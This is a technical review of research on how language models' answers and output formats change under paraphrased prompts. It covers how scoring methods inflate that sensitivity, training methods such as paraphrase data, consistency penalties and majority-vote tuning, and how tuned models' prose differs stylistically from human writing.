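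GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The version of the paper Dong and colleagues presented at a July 2026 conference still covers 46 models and reports the same largest drop. In their results, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, so current models probably score above 78.4%.

### Stable content and unstable format

A model can make the same decision under every wording of a request but present it differently. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, separated the decision from its presentation by having eight open models sort 4,000 short news items into world, sports, business, and science or technology. The models had to answer in JSON, a format with named fields that other programs can read, giving the category, a short supporting quotation from the item, and a list of three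 telling words or phrases. Each model ran four prompts, an original and three rewordings, three times each on every item.

The table gives results for the two models whose categories stayed stable while their output format varied. "Usable JSON" is the percentage of outputs from which a program could extract valid JSON, and "same category" is the percentage of items that got the same category as under the original prompt.

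| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, usable JSON | Qwen2.5 7B, same category | Llama 3 8B, usable JSON | Llama 3 8B, same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6 | – | 94.7 | – |
| Rewording 1 | 31.2 | 94.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 |
| Rewording 2 | 97.9 | 95.4 | 27.8 | 91.9 |
| Rewording 3 | 30.9 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 93.9 |

Random sampling cannot explain the drops in usable JSON. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original prompt three times, Qwen2.5 either produced usable JSON every time or failed every time for 98.4% of the items. It gave the same category all three times for 97.7%. Agreement across rewordings was slightly lower, at 94% to 95%, which suggests that wording has a small effect on content too.

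A small difference between the prompts may account for Qwen2.5's failures. In one example, it correctly chose sports for an item about golf's Ryder Cup, but wrote the three telling phrases without the brackets that mark a list in JSON. The original prompt and rewording 2 specify that this field must be a list. Qwen2.5 broke the format on rewordings 1 and 3, which ask only for three phrases. A person would probably still infer that a list was wanted, but the four prompts are not quite equivalent. This difference does not explain the failures of Llama 3, which were mostly on rewordings 1 and 2.

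Five of the other six models produced usable JSON at rates of about 85% or more under every wording, but this consistency did not make them good at the task. Mistral 7B met all the requirements for the three fields in only 41% to 44% of its outputs, whichever prompt it received.

The remaining model, Olmo 3 7B, appeared to change even its categories, with agreement between wordings of only 20% to 35%. However, its category was the same in all three runs of the original prompt for just 34% of items, and it produced usable JSON in all three for almost the same share. Many of its outputs may have contained no category that the software could find, perhaps because they reached the 150-token limit before giving one. In that case, the low agreement would be another failure of format.

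Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found a more drastic loss of format. They wrote five variants of each of 150 queries and gave them to five compact models from 2025 at a temperature of zero. Some of the original prompts called for a bare label or a single option, but the models often answered the reworded versions in conversational prose. About 22% of the responses contained the correct label, and the rest fell outside the set of permitted answers. The type of task predicted the loss of format better than the choice of model did.

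A model that replies to a yes-or-no question with a sensible paragraph may give the right answer without using either word, so the 22% does not measure accuracy. Some of the variants also expanded on the original request, which could make a longer reply seem appropriate. A person reading the reply might not mind the change, but a program that expects one word would either stop or record a mistake.

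### How scoring creates apparent sensitivity

Tests of language models often rely on a program that scores answers rigidly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier research comes from this scoring. They gave seven models six tests, with 12 prompt templates for each test, and scored the results in two ways.

Multiple-choice tests are often scored without having the model write an answer. The software compares the probabilities of the options, such as the letters A to D, as continuations of the prompt and takes the most likely one as the model's choice. With some templates, a chat model would begin its answer with a phrase such as "The correct answer is". All four letters then have very low probabilities, and the most likely of them may not be the one the model would have written after that phrase.

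On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Hua and colleagues let the model write its answer and had a judge model compare it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

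On the MATH problems, the scoring software recognised different ways of writing the same result, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's. The rigid methods created sensitivity because they counted a change in how a model expressed its answer as a change in the answer.

A model's average accuracy can stay the same across wordings even when its individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in one wording. In another wording, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is 80% both times, although 20 answers have changed between right and wrong.

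Hua and colleagues' own data contain many changes of this kind. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of questions. The other 27% got right answers with some templates and wrong answers with others, even though the model always chose the most probable token. The verdict stayed the same for 88% of questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, 68% on MATH, and 52% on GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions.

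Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence of stability, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare models by their average scores. The figures are less reassuring for someone who asks one question in one wording. They may also slightly overstate consistency, since two different wrong answers count as the same verdict.

Judge models can also be sensitive to how their instructions are worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models choose the better response from each pair, using two equivalent judging prompts. GPT-4o mini chose the same response under both prompts for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so for 7. The sample is very small, and the task is harder than the one Hua's group set, where the judge was given the correct answer. The verdicts of the judge in Hua's group's study closely matched those of people, and a different judge model gave almost the same results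 on ARC-Challenge.

Better wording in the judge's prompt may not solve the problem. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether any of six features of 50 judging prompts made different judge models agree more, and none did so consistently. Strict instructions about the output format seemed to help at first, but the effect shrank by more than half, and could have been due to chance, once the analysis accounted for the prompts' other features.

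Scoring matters less when researchers fix the format and compare labels directly. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a recent Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label work tasks by how exposed they are to automation. Its researchers then relabelled 1,000 tasks using three rewordings of the system prompt that required the same output format. The new labels matched the originals on whether a task was exposed at all for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks. On a finer scale of exposure, 96% to 98% of the new labels were within one step of the originals, so the wording mostly affected borderline cases.

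### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Random sampling can cause some of the disagreement between answers, so a careful test also runs the same wording several times. But repetition alone is a poor test of consistency, because a model can be much more predictable for one fixed prompt than across several phrasings of the same request.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* examines models that act as survey respondents. In one experiment, GPT-4o received 100 combinations of a description of a person and a question with five possible answers, 50 times each. For 57 of the combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times, even at a temperature of 1. Judged by these repetitions, the model's answers would seem very settled.

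A second experiment separated repetition from rewording. Four open models answered five open-ended survey questions, for example about the country's most important problem or the respondent's main source of news. Each model gave 200 answers to one fixed prompt, 200 to versions with different spacing or punctuation, and 200 to a random mixture of ten paraphrases. The researchers measured the variety of the answers by their entropy,

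$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of responses that give answer $a$. If every response is the same, $H$ is zero. If $n$ answers are equally common, $H$ is $\ln n$, so $e^H$ can be read as an effective number of different answers.

Changes in spacing and punctuation raised the entropy by only 0.01 on average, while paraphrasing raised it by 0.98, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. When Qwen3 8B had to name the respondent's city of residence, entropy rose from 0.38 to 2.37, or from about 1.5 effective answers to nearly 11. When the same model had to name the main source of news, the effective number of answers rose from about 3 to 24.

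Entropy rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question, and it rose most where the answers to the fixed prompt had varied least. It clearly fell in the other two, where the answers to the fixed prompt were already very varied.

These questions have no correct answer, and a paraphrase can slightly change what a question seems to ask, so the added variety is not necessarily a fault. The fixed prompt may also happen to produce less variety than most of the ten paraphrases would individually. In either case, repeating the fixed prompt 200 times would make the model's answers to the question seem more consistent than they are.

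*Artificial Hivemind* found a much smaller difference between repeated and reworded prompts, but it measured how similar whole responses were overall, while the survey experiment counted distinct short answers.

Random sampling can also make the effect of wording look larger than it is. Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025), in *RCScore*, gave ten open models the same problems with the instruction worded as a statement, question, exclamation or command. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B differed by 16.7 points (five problems) between the best and worst wordings with sampling at a temperature of 1. The difference was 6.7 points (two problems) when the model always chose the most probable token. With so few problems, a good part of the larger gap may be chance.

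The wording of the instruction changed the models' writing style even without random sampling. Jang and colleagues scored how similar a model's four answers to each problem were in grammar, vocabulary and organisation, where 1 would mean identical. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.44 with sampling. Without sampling, only the wording of the instruction varied, and the average was 0.67.

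*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) compares the effect of rewording a question with that of repeating it exactly. The study used about 6,000 runs with reworded questions and 6,000 repeats of identical ones, on models from OpenAI and Anthropic that recommended products to buyers. It measures the overlap between two lists of brands by dividing the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five brands score 0.25 if they share two brands and 0.43 if they share three.

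Cosmetic changes, such as asking for the "top" customer-management software instead of the "best", gave an average overlap of 0.288, lower than when the question stayed the same. Overlap fell to 0.135 when the new wording added a condition, such as that the software was for a startup, but a new condition ought to change the list. These assistants look up information before they answer, and a new wording can bring up different pages, so some of the inconsistency may come from the search and not from the language model, although a buyer who sees only the final list cannot tell which caused it.

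## Training a model to treat different wordings alike

A model can answer one wording of a request well and fail on another. This is partly because the loss in instruction tuning scores each pair of request and response separately and never compares the answers to two wordings. If the data contains only one wording, training changes the answer to the other only as far as the model generalises.

Even when the training data includes both wordings, the average loss may not show that the model treats them differently. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other. The losses are 0.105 and 0.511, which average 0.308. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.735 under both wordings would have the same average loss. If training reduced the loss to zero, both probabilities would be 1 and the difference would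 disappear, but the model might still treat wordings outside the training data differently.

### More wordings in the data

The simplest remedy is to paraphrase the instructions and pair every version with the same answer. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, using 700 academic tasks and two sizes each of Llama-2 and Vicuna, an early open chat model. They compared two kinds of fine-tuning, both with 100 examples per task. Ordinary fine-tuning used the original instruction for all 100 examples, while the alternative used ten wordings of the instruction with ten examples each.

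They then gave the models 56 new tasks in ten wordings each and had GPT-4 judge whether pairs of answers agreed. For all four models, more pairs agreed after fine-tuning with paraphrased instructions than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the size of the gain varied. The share of agreeing pairs rose from 70.9% to 77.5% for Vicuna 7B and only from 75.1% to 75.9% for Llama-2 13B.

Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes raised agreement more than training on paraphrases did. For Llama-2 7B, agreement rose from 57.4% to 77.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, and paraphrases added another 2.2 points. Fine-tuning can do this because a model that learns to give the right kind of answer will also give more consistent answers, even without training on varied wordings.

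Adding more paraphrases does not always help. When Zhao and colleagues kept the training set the same size, Vicuna 13B did better with ten wordings per task than with one, but its performance fell again with 20 or 30. Each extra wording left room for fewer different examples of the task.

Paraphrases written by a language model are usually fluent, whereas people make typing mistakes and leave words out. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) deliberately damaged the instructions in their training data. They removed common words such as "the", or shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled about a quarter of the words, and left the rest of each example unchanged. The data came from three instruction sets totalling 122,806 examples. They fine-tuned base versions of Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) on it, varying the share of damaged instructions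 from none to all.

The gains were small, and the clearest was for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU. With damaged test prompts, it scored 72.8% after training on damaged instructions and 71.4% after training on clean ones. Training on damaged instructions also gave it a slightly higher score on clean prompts, 78.6% compared with 78.1%. For Qwen2.5 72B, the difference on damaged prompts was 0.1 percentage points.

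For Qwen2.5 7B, damaging some of the tuning instructions seems mainly to have kept instruction tuning from making the model worse. On a set of hard reasoning problems with damaged prompts, the base model scored 54.9%. It scored 50.6% after tuning on clean instructions and 54.8% after tuning with half the instructions damaged.

Some of the mathematics results are hard to believe. The same model, tuned on clean instructions, scored 80.6% on GSM8K with no damaged prompts, 12.6% with a quarter of them damaged, and 44.6% with all of them damaged. Damaging more prompts should not raise the score, so the mixed sets were probably scored incorrectly.

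Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noise works as regularisation, discouraging a model from fitting the training examples too exactly. Their further experiments fit this explanation, but also suggest that the wording of the instructions matters little in this kind of training. When they shuffled all the words in every instruction in a version of Alpaca's data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.0% on clean GSM8K problems, compared with 56.0% after training on the intact instructions. The margin of error was about two points, so scrambling the instructions did no visible harm. Hewitt's group had similarly found that models can learn to answer requests by training on responses alone.

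Pairing a damaged instruction with the original answer is risky because the damage can change the meaning. In one test question, replacing a single word turned "the correct adjective order" into "the following adjective order", and the tuned 70B Llama model chose the wrong option. A model that learns to ignore such changes may also ignore a changed word that matters. The study measured accuracy on damaged prompts and did not check whether answers to different wordings agreed, so it provides only indirect evidence about wording consistency.

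### Training on close relatives of the test

General instruction data may not make a model that already follows instructions more consistent across wordings. Dong and colleagues created IFEval++, which counts a case only if the model passes all ten versions of a prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for 312 steps on two datasets. One was Alpaca, whose requests have little to do with the test. For the other, they generated new variants of the IFEval prompts, sampled several answers to each from Llama 3.3 70B and kept only those that passed a check, a method called rejection sampling.

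Training on Alpaca slightly lowered the score on all ten versions. Training on the variants raised it steadily, to above 45% after 200 steps. Dong and colleagues conclude that this kind of reliability depends more on examples close in meaning to the test prompts than on the amount of data.

The experiment is weak evidence that training on variants would make a model more reliable on requests that a developer hasn't listed in advance. The two datasets differed in the quality of their answers as well as in their prompts, since a much stronger model wrote the answers to the variants. The researchers also removed only exact copies of test prompts from the training data. The training and test variants came from the same 541 originals, so the model could have been trained on a request for a 400-word blog post about sleep and then tested on almost the same request. The method is still a good way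 to make a model reliable on requests that a developer can list, such as the common questions in a shop's help service.

### A penalty for different answers

Another approach is to add a term to the loss that grows as the answers to two wordings move apart. For a reference wording $r$ and a paraphrase $i$, such an objective can be written as

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[-\ln p_r(y)-\ln p_i(y)\bigr]+\lambda\sum_a p_r(a)\ln\frac{p_r(a)}{p_i(a)},$$

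where $p_r(a)$ and $p_i(a)$ are the probabilities of answer $a$ under the two wordings and $y$ is the correct answer. The first part is the ordinary loss. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For answers longer than one token, the software compares the distributions at each position.

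In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for "yes", those for "no" are 0.1 and 0.4. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.365-0.139=0.226.$$

With $\lambda=0.8$, the penalty adds 0.181 to the ordinary loss of 0.308, for a total of 0.489. The model with 0.735 under both wordings pays no penalty and stays at 0.308, so the objective now separates the two models. The penalty is also zero if both wordings give "yes" a probability of 0.1, which is why the ordinary loss has to stay in. (The KL divergence is not symmetric. With the wordings swapped, it would be 0.311.)

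Sun and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, also with a weight of 0.8, to reduce the drop in accuracy they had found with unfamiliar instructions. They kept the model's parameters fixed and trained a soft prompt, a short series of artificial tokens placed before the instruction. These tokens don't correspond to words, and training adjusts their numerical representations directly. They trained the soft prompt on 1,000 tasks from Alpaca and 986 examples from the Flan collection, with paraphrases by GPT-4.

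On the tested part of BIG-bench, accuracy with new instructions rose from 42.9% to 46.6% for Alpaca 7B and from 51.9% to 53.7% for Flan-T5 3B. Alpaca's disadvantage with new instructions shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3. Soft prompts trained on the same paraphrases without the penalty raised accuracy by only 0.1 and 0.2 points, so the penalty accounted for nearly all of the gain in this experiment.

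A penalty can also apply to a model's internal representations instead of its output. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, contrastive instruction tuning (Yan and others, 2024). It brings the internal states for paraphrases of the same request closer together and pushes apart the states for requests that share an instruction but have different inputs and answers. Without this separation, a model could satisfy the penalty by representing all requests alike. On instructions with types of alterations not seen in training, such as typing errors, the method raised accuracy by an average of 2.5% over continued ordinary instruction tuning.

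### Learning from the model's own majority

All of these methods need correct answers for training. Swarm distillation, a 2022 method, uses only a penalty on disagreement, which can be calculated without correct answers. It draws the distributions for all wordings towards their average. If four wordings of a question give "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is about 0.69, so the method makes the two confident answers less confident. Hejabi and colleagues cite later work in which swarm distillation improved consistency but lowered accuracy.

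Their own method, Flip-Flop Consistency, first takes a vote. Three of the four wordings in the example favour "yes", so "yes" becomes the training answer for all of them. If no answer has more than half the votes, the method skips the question. The loss then has up to three parts:

- The ordinary loss, with the majority answer in place of a known correct one.
- A penalty for differences among the wordings that favour the majority answer most confidently.
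- A penalty that draws the remaining wordings towards the average of that confident group. If the group consists of the first two wordings, the target is about 0.93 instead of 0.69.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 11 classification datasets, one at a time, with 4 to 15 wordings per dataset. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of the same question get the same answer. They measured correctness with F1, a score that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. Average agreement rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, and average F1 rose from 47.5 to 56.5. Swarm distillation lowered agreement by 0.4 points in the same comparison.

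In Hejabi and colleagues' experiments, the two penalties added little to the gains from giving all wordings the same training answer. With only the ordinary loss on the majority answer, agreement rose by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, compared with 11.6 and 8.9 for the full method. As they argue, though, the ordinary loss alone does not guarantee that the wordings' distributions will match.

The result may differ from Sun's because Hejabi's group ran its main tests on material closer to the training data. Sun and colleagues trained a small number of extra parameters on general instruction data and tested them on other tasks. Hejabi's group tested each model on new questions from the dataset it was trained on, with the wordings used in training. In stricter tests of the full method, agreement on other datasets rose in 64 of 80 combinations of training and test data, and the average gain across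 all 80 was 7.5 points. Training on some of a dataset's wordings also improved results on the others. The group did not report these stricter tests for the version without penalties, so the penalties may still help more with unfamiliar wordings.

### Preferring correct answers under every wording

Preference training can use different wordings of an instruction to generate examples. In the second stage of their method, Zhao and colleagues took the model they had tuned on paraphrases and had it answer each question once under every wording of the instruction. The model then graded its own answers. An answer of the wrong type, such as repeating a number when the task asked what the number referred to, got 0. An incorrect answer of the right type got 1, and a correct answer got 2.

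Each training pair consists of a correct answer and one with a lower grade. If $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{bad}}$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to them, the loss for the pair is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \ln p_{\text{bad}}-\ln p_{\text{good}}\bigr).$$

If the worse answer has a probability of 0.3 and the better one 0.2, the loss is 0.41. Once the better answer is at least as probable as the worse one, the loss is zero. The group added to this the ordinary loss on the highest-graded answer, and scores were lower without it.

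The table gives results before and after this stage on the 56 unseen tasks. Agreement is the percentage of answer pairs that GPT-4 judged consistent. Overlap is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Agreement, paraphrases only | Agreement, with preference stage | Overlap, paraphrases only | Overlap, with preference stage |
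|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 77.5 | 83.0 | 38.9 | 41.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 82.7 | 83.9 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 79.2 | 81.1 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 75.9 | 81.0 | 33.8 | 37.1 |

Agreement and overlap rose for every model, so the greater agreement did not come from repeating bad answers. The researchers themselves graded answers to prompts where Vicuna 13B had changed its answer after both stages. They rated 44% of the new answers fully correct, compared with 14% of the old ones.

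The method grades every answer separately instead of rewarding agreement directly. Agreement increases because the model learns to prefer a correct answer under each wording. The model sees the reference answer when it grades, so the grades are not quite "self-rewards", as the paper calls them, and developers would need known answers to use the method in this form. The quality of the grading also matters. When the original Vicuna 13B graded the answers in place of the fine-tuned version, overlap fell to 39.6, below its level before the preference stage.

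Vicuna 13B's final agreement score was slightly above GPT-4's 83.0%. The comparison favors Vicuna, which had just been trained on hundreds of tasks from the same collection. The preference stage also added three passes over the training data. Some of Vicuna's gain could be due to this additional training alone, since there was no comparison in which the model had the same amount of extra supervised training.

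### When consistency costs accuracy

Training on a majority answer makes a model more consistent even when the majority is wrong. Hejabi and colleagues also applied their method to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. For Qwen2.5, the majority answers were least reliable on WiC and two other datasets, and agreement rose on all three without a real improvement in F1. A developer without correct answers would see only the rise in agreement, but a small set of questions with known answers would be enough to reveal the problem.

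Accuracy can fall even when the training answers are correct. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned three small models on about 7,200 multiple-choice questions, each with a paraphrase. Choi instructed the models to restate the question, paraphrase it, and check that they would choose the same option. Choi then measured how much accuracy varied between three wordings of each question, with the options in eight different orders. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics questions, the average standard deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.20, but so did accuracy, from 73.8% to 68.5%.

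This loss was not typical. On mathematics, Qwen3 4B became more accurate and more consistent, while Mistral 7B became more accurate but slightly less consistent. All three models improved on both measures in general knowledge. Llama's gains in consistency are also less impressive than they look, because Choi chose the questions by testing Llama and keeping those it answered inconsistently. Almost any further training would change some of its answers, and on questions chosen this way a change is likely to look like an improvement.

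The training method can hurt accuracy more than the paraphrases do. When Sun and colleagues trained all the weights of Flan-T5 3B on their paraphrased data, its average accuracy fell from 47.8% to 39.8% on MMLU and from 54.0% to 45.3% on BIG-bench. Adding the penalty barely helped on BIG-bench. They report a single learning rate, 0.0005, which is high for training all the weights of a model this size, so a lower rate might have avoided much of the loss. Soft prompts limit this risk because they leave the original weights unchanged.

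Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, found that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one style of instruction improved its answers to that style but generally made it worse at following instructions in others. A developer who trains a model on many paraphrases in the same style may therefore make it more dependent on that style.

### More computation at answer time

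Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use more computation on each request. In their rejection-sampling test on IFEval++, Dong and colleagues drew several answers to every prompt at a temperature of 1 and counted the prompt as passed if any answer met the requirements. Scores rose quickly and levelled off at about 12 answers. Even Qwen3 4B, with three answers per prompt, scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in their main comparison, did with one.

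A simple calculation shows why a few extra answers help so much. If a model passes each prompt with probability $q$, independently each time, the chance that at least one of $n$ answers passes for all ten versions is

$$\bigl[1-(1-q)^n\bigr]^{10}.$$

For $q=0.8$, this is 11% with one answer and 92% with three. Real gains are smaller, because a model that fails a prompt once is more likely to fail it again, and on some prompts it may fail every time. That would also explain why the scores level off.

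These results depend on a way to pick out a good answer. A short program can do this for a word limit, but in practice another model would first have to extract the requirements from the user's message, and its mistakes would lower the scores. The method also takes extra computation on every request, whereas developers train the model only once.

Longer reasoning needs no separate checker, though it did not help every model. Dong and colleagues read the reasoning and found that models often used it to work out what the user wanted, which could make small changes in wording matter less.

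For questions with short answers, a vote can replace the checker. The software puts the question to the model in several wordings and returns the most common answer. Hejabi and colleagues based their training method on this approach, citing a 2024 study in which it gave the best overall accuracy on 11 classification tasks. Training on the majority answer teaches the model to give that answer directly, so users do not have to pay for several answers. But the trained model also learns the majority's mistakes, while software that votes on each request can report when different wordings produced different answers.

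Neither a vote nor a simple checking program works well for open-ended writing. Ten good birthday messages for the same aunt may all be different, so a vote would produce no majority, and a program can count their words but cannot measure how much she would like each one.

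## Where the written style of answers comes from

The answers in a model's training data partly determine whether its own answers sound like the work of one writer, even when they say different things. Supervised fine-tuning tends to reproduce the mixture of styles in that data, and preference training can then shift the mixture. The resulting prose is often easy to recognise, but its style is not always coherent.

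### Mixed styles in the data

Suppose 70% of the training answers to a certain kind of request open with a friendly phrase such as "Great question!" and 30% go straight to the point. If the model gives the friendly opening a probability of $p$, its average loss on the choice of opening is

$$L(p)=-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model chooses the friendly opening with probability $p=0.7$. A model that chose it 99% of the time would have a loss of 1.39, because it would predict the other 30% of the examples very badly. The best fit therefore keeps the proportions in the data. A real model has to generalise from limited data, so it will match them only roughly.

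With sampling at a temperature of 1, two answers from this model open the same way 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). Ten answers all open the same way only about 3% of the time ($0.7^{10}+0.3^{10}$), so a user who sends ten such requests will almost certainly see both openings. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of answers with the friendly opening rises to 84%, and ten answers all match 19% of the time. If the software always picks the most likely token, all ten answers open with the friendly phrase, even though the model still gives the other opening a 30% probability.

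Inconsistency in style can reappear when the topic changes. Suppose requests about code and personal matters are equally common, and the 70% rate of friendly openings is an average of 95% for code and 45% for personal matters. The model can learn the two rates separately. If it always picks the most likely token, it will then open every answer about code warmly and every answer about personal matters abruptly, which is probably the wrong way round.

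Individual answers usually stick to one style because the model predicts each token from the text before it. If friendly answers in the training data end with an offer of further help and the others do not, a model that fits the data best will reproduce that pattern. Style is less consistent on requests unlike the training data. For example, Hewitt's model trained on mathematics ended otherwise ordinary answers with the notation its dataset used for results.

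Developers who want one voice can edit the data to give the answers a uniform tone, as LIMA's makers did. Most large datasets, such as Rufus-Air's, combine answers from many models, each presumably with its own style. Preference training may not preserve the proportions of these styles, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred answers become more likely relative to the rejected ones. If people or judge models consistently prefer one way of opening an answer, it can replace the others.

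### Training on answers in one style

Uniform training answers may also make a model better at its tasks. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) divides the style of a response into two elements. Linguistic form is how the response presents its content, including function words (such as "the" and "however"), sentence structure, punctuation, headings and bullet points. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is, given the request. When someone asks about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 predictably suggests merge sort or quicksort, while a person on a forum might suggest Stooge sort, a notoriously slow method.

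One way to estimate surprisal is perplexity, which for a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a request $x$ is

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\ln p(y\mid x)\right).$$

An average loss of 0.61 per token, for example, gives a perplexity of 1.84. If the model predicted every token with certainty, the perplexity would be 1.

To test the two elements, the group took coding questions and human answers from Stack Exchange, then created two more sets of answers. For the first, a chat model rewrote each human answer, changing the form but mostly keeping the content. For the second, the chat model answered each question without seeing the human answer, so the content could change too. After filtering, 944 questions remained. The group fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B on each set and measured how often each resulting model's first attempt at a programming problem passed the tests, averaged over four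 programming languages.

In the table, "vocabulary spread" is the standard deviation, across answers, of each answer's ratio of different words to total words. A lower figure means more uniform answers. GPT-4 scored helpfulness and correctness on samples of 100 answers.

| Training answers | Vocabulary spread | Helpfulness | Correctness | Code accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 24.2 | 3.29 | 3.70 | 26.6 |
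| GPT-3.5, rewriting the human answer | 8.2 | 3.44 | 3.70 | 29.8 |
| GPT-3.5, answering alone | 8.1 | 3.32 | 3.45 | 31.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, rewriting | 11.9 | 3.14 | 3.54 | 29.8 |
| Llama-2 70B, answering alone | 13.5 | 3.18 | 2.71 | 30.9 |
| Llama-2 13B, rewriting | 7.5 | 2.65 | 2.68 | 26.6 |
| Llama-2 13B, answering alone | 8.9 | 1.85 | 1.70 | 26.4 |

The comparison between the human answers and GPT-3.5's rewritten versions is the most informative. Both sets were about equally good and made much the same points, but the rewritten answers were far more uniform, and accuracy rose by 3.3 points. When GPT-3.5 answered alone, accuracy rose by another 1.2 points. Li and colleagues attribute the second gain to more consistent surprisal. But on the coding data, the standard deviation of perplexity fell only from 0.33 to 0.30, so the evidence for that explanation is weak.

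Poor quality cancelled the gain from uniform answers. The answers that Llama-2 13B wrote alone were nearly as uniform as GPT-3.5's, but their quality scores were only about half those of the human answers, and the model trained on them was no more accurate than the one trained on human answers. Llama-2 70B's own answers lost less quality, and although they were clearly less correct than the human ones, training on them still raised accuracy to 30.9%.

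Uniformity may explain only part of the gains. Answers that a chat model writes alone are also more predictable on average, and a model may learn more easily from predictable text. A dataset written uniformly in an unusual style would help separate the two explanations, but the group did not test one.

They also trained a program to pick out the most consistent examples from existing datasets. OLMo 7B's developers had tuned it on about 320,000 examples merged from many sources, and that version won 3.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. A version tuned on 5,000 examples chosen by the program won 5.6%. The program had learned to rank GPT-3.5's answers above answers it had rewritten, and those above human answers, so it may have chosen examples partly because they resembled GPT-3.5's writing. When GPT-3.5 had written all the answers in a dataset, the program was typically only 1 to 3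 points better than other selection methods. This fits the group's explanation, since such data contains little inconsistency to remove.

The study measured how well the trained models did their tasks but did not check whether their answers read as if one author had written them. The calculation with the two openings suggests that uniform data would also make the style of answers more consistent, but accuracy on programming problems is not evidence of this.

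### How tuned models' prose differs from people's

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of a human text and had them write the next 500. They compared each result with what the human author had written next, counting 66 features of vocabulary and grammar from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. The texts included academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and film scripts. All six models produced usable continuations for 8,290 of the texts.

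The tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "She closed the laptop, sighing at the clock," at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 5.3 times. The tuned models also used about 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations as humans did. Nominalizations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". Together these features make prose dense and heavy with nouns.

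The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to the human rates. A simple classifier distinguished their text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with at least 93% for most of the tuned models. A more flexible classifier did well on the base models too, so their text still differs from human text. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* used a similar method in English and Czech. It combines Biber's features into dimensions, such as how narrative a text is. For each dimension $d$, the score is

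$$b_d=\frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\text{SE}_d},$$

where $\overline{\Delta v_d}$ is the average difference between the human continuations and the model's. $\text{SE}_d$ is the standard error of the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts, which allows for the fact that people's style also varies within a text.

In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing, and davinci-002, an older base model from OpenAI, also did very well on a dimension where most models failed. This dimension measures how much a text relies on its situation (with words such as "here" and "yesterday") instead of spelling out its references. The chat version of GPT-3.5 and the version that simply continues text differed mainly in fiction, and their news and academic writing was much the same. The version that continues text had also been through preference training, so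 this is not a clean comparison of base and tuned models.

The advantage of base models does not carry over to Czech. Most of them could not produce usable Czech and instead repeated themselves or switched to English. Claude 3 Opus, a tuned model, came closest to human style, but it was still about as far from it as the worst models were in English.

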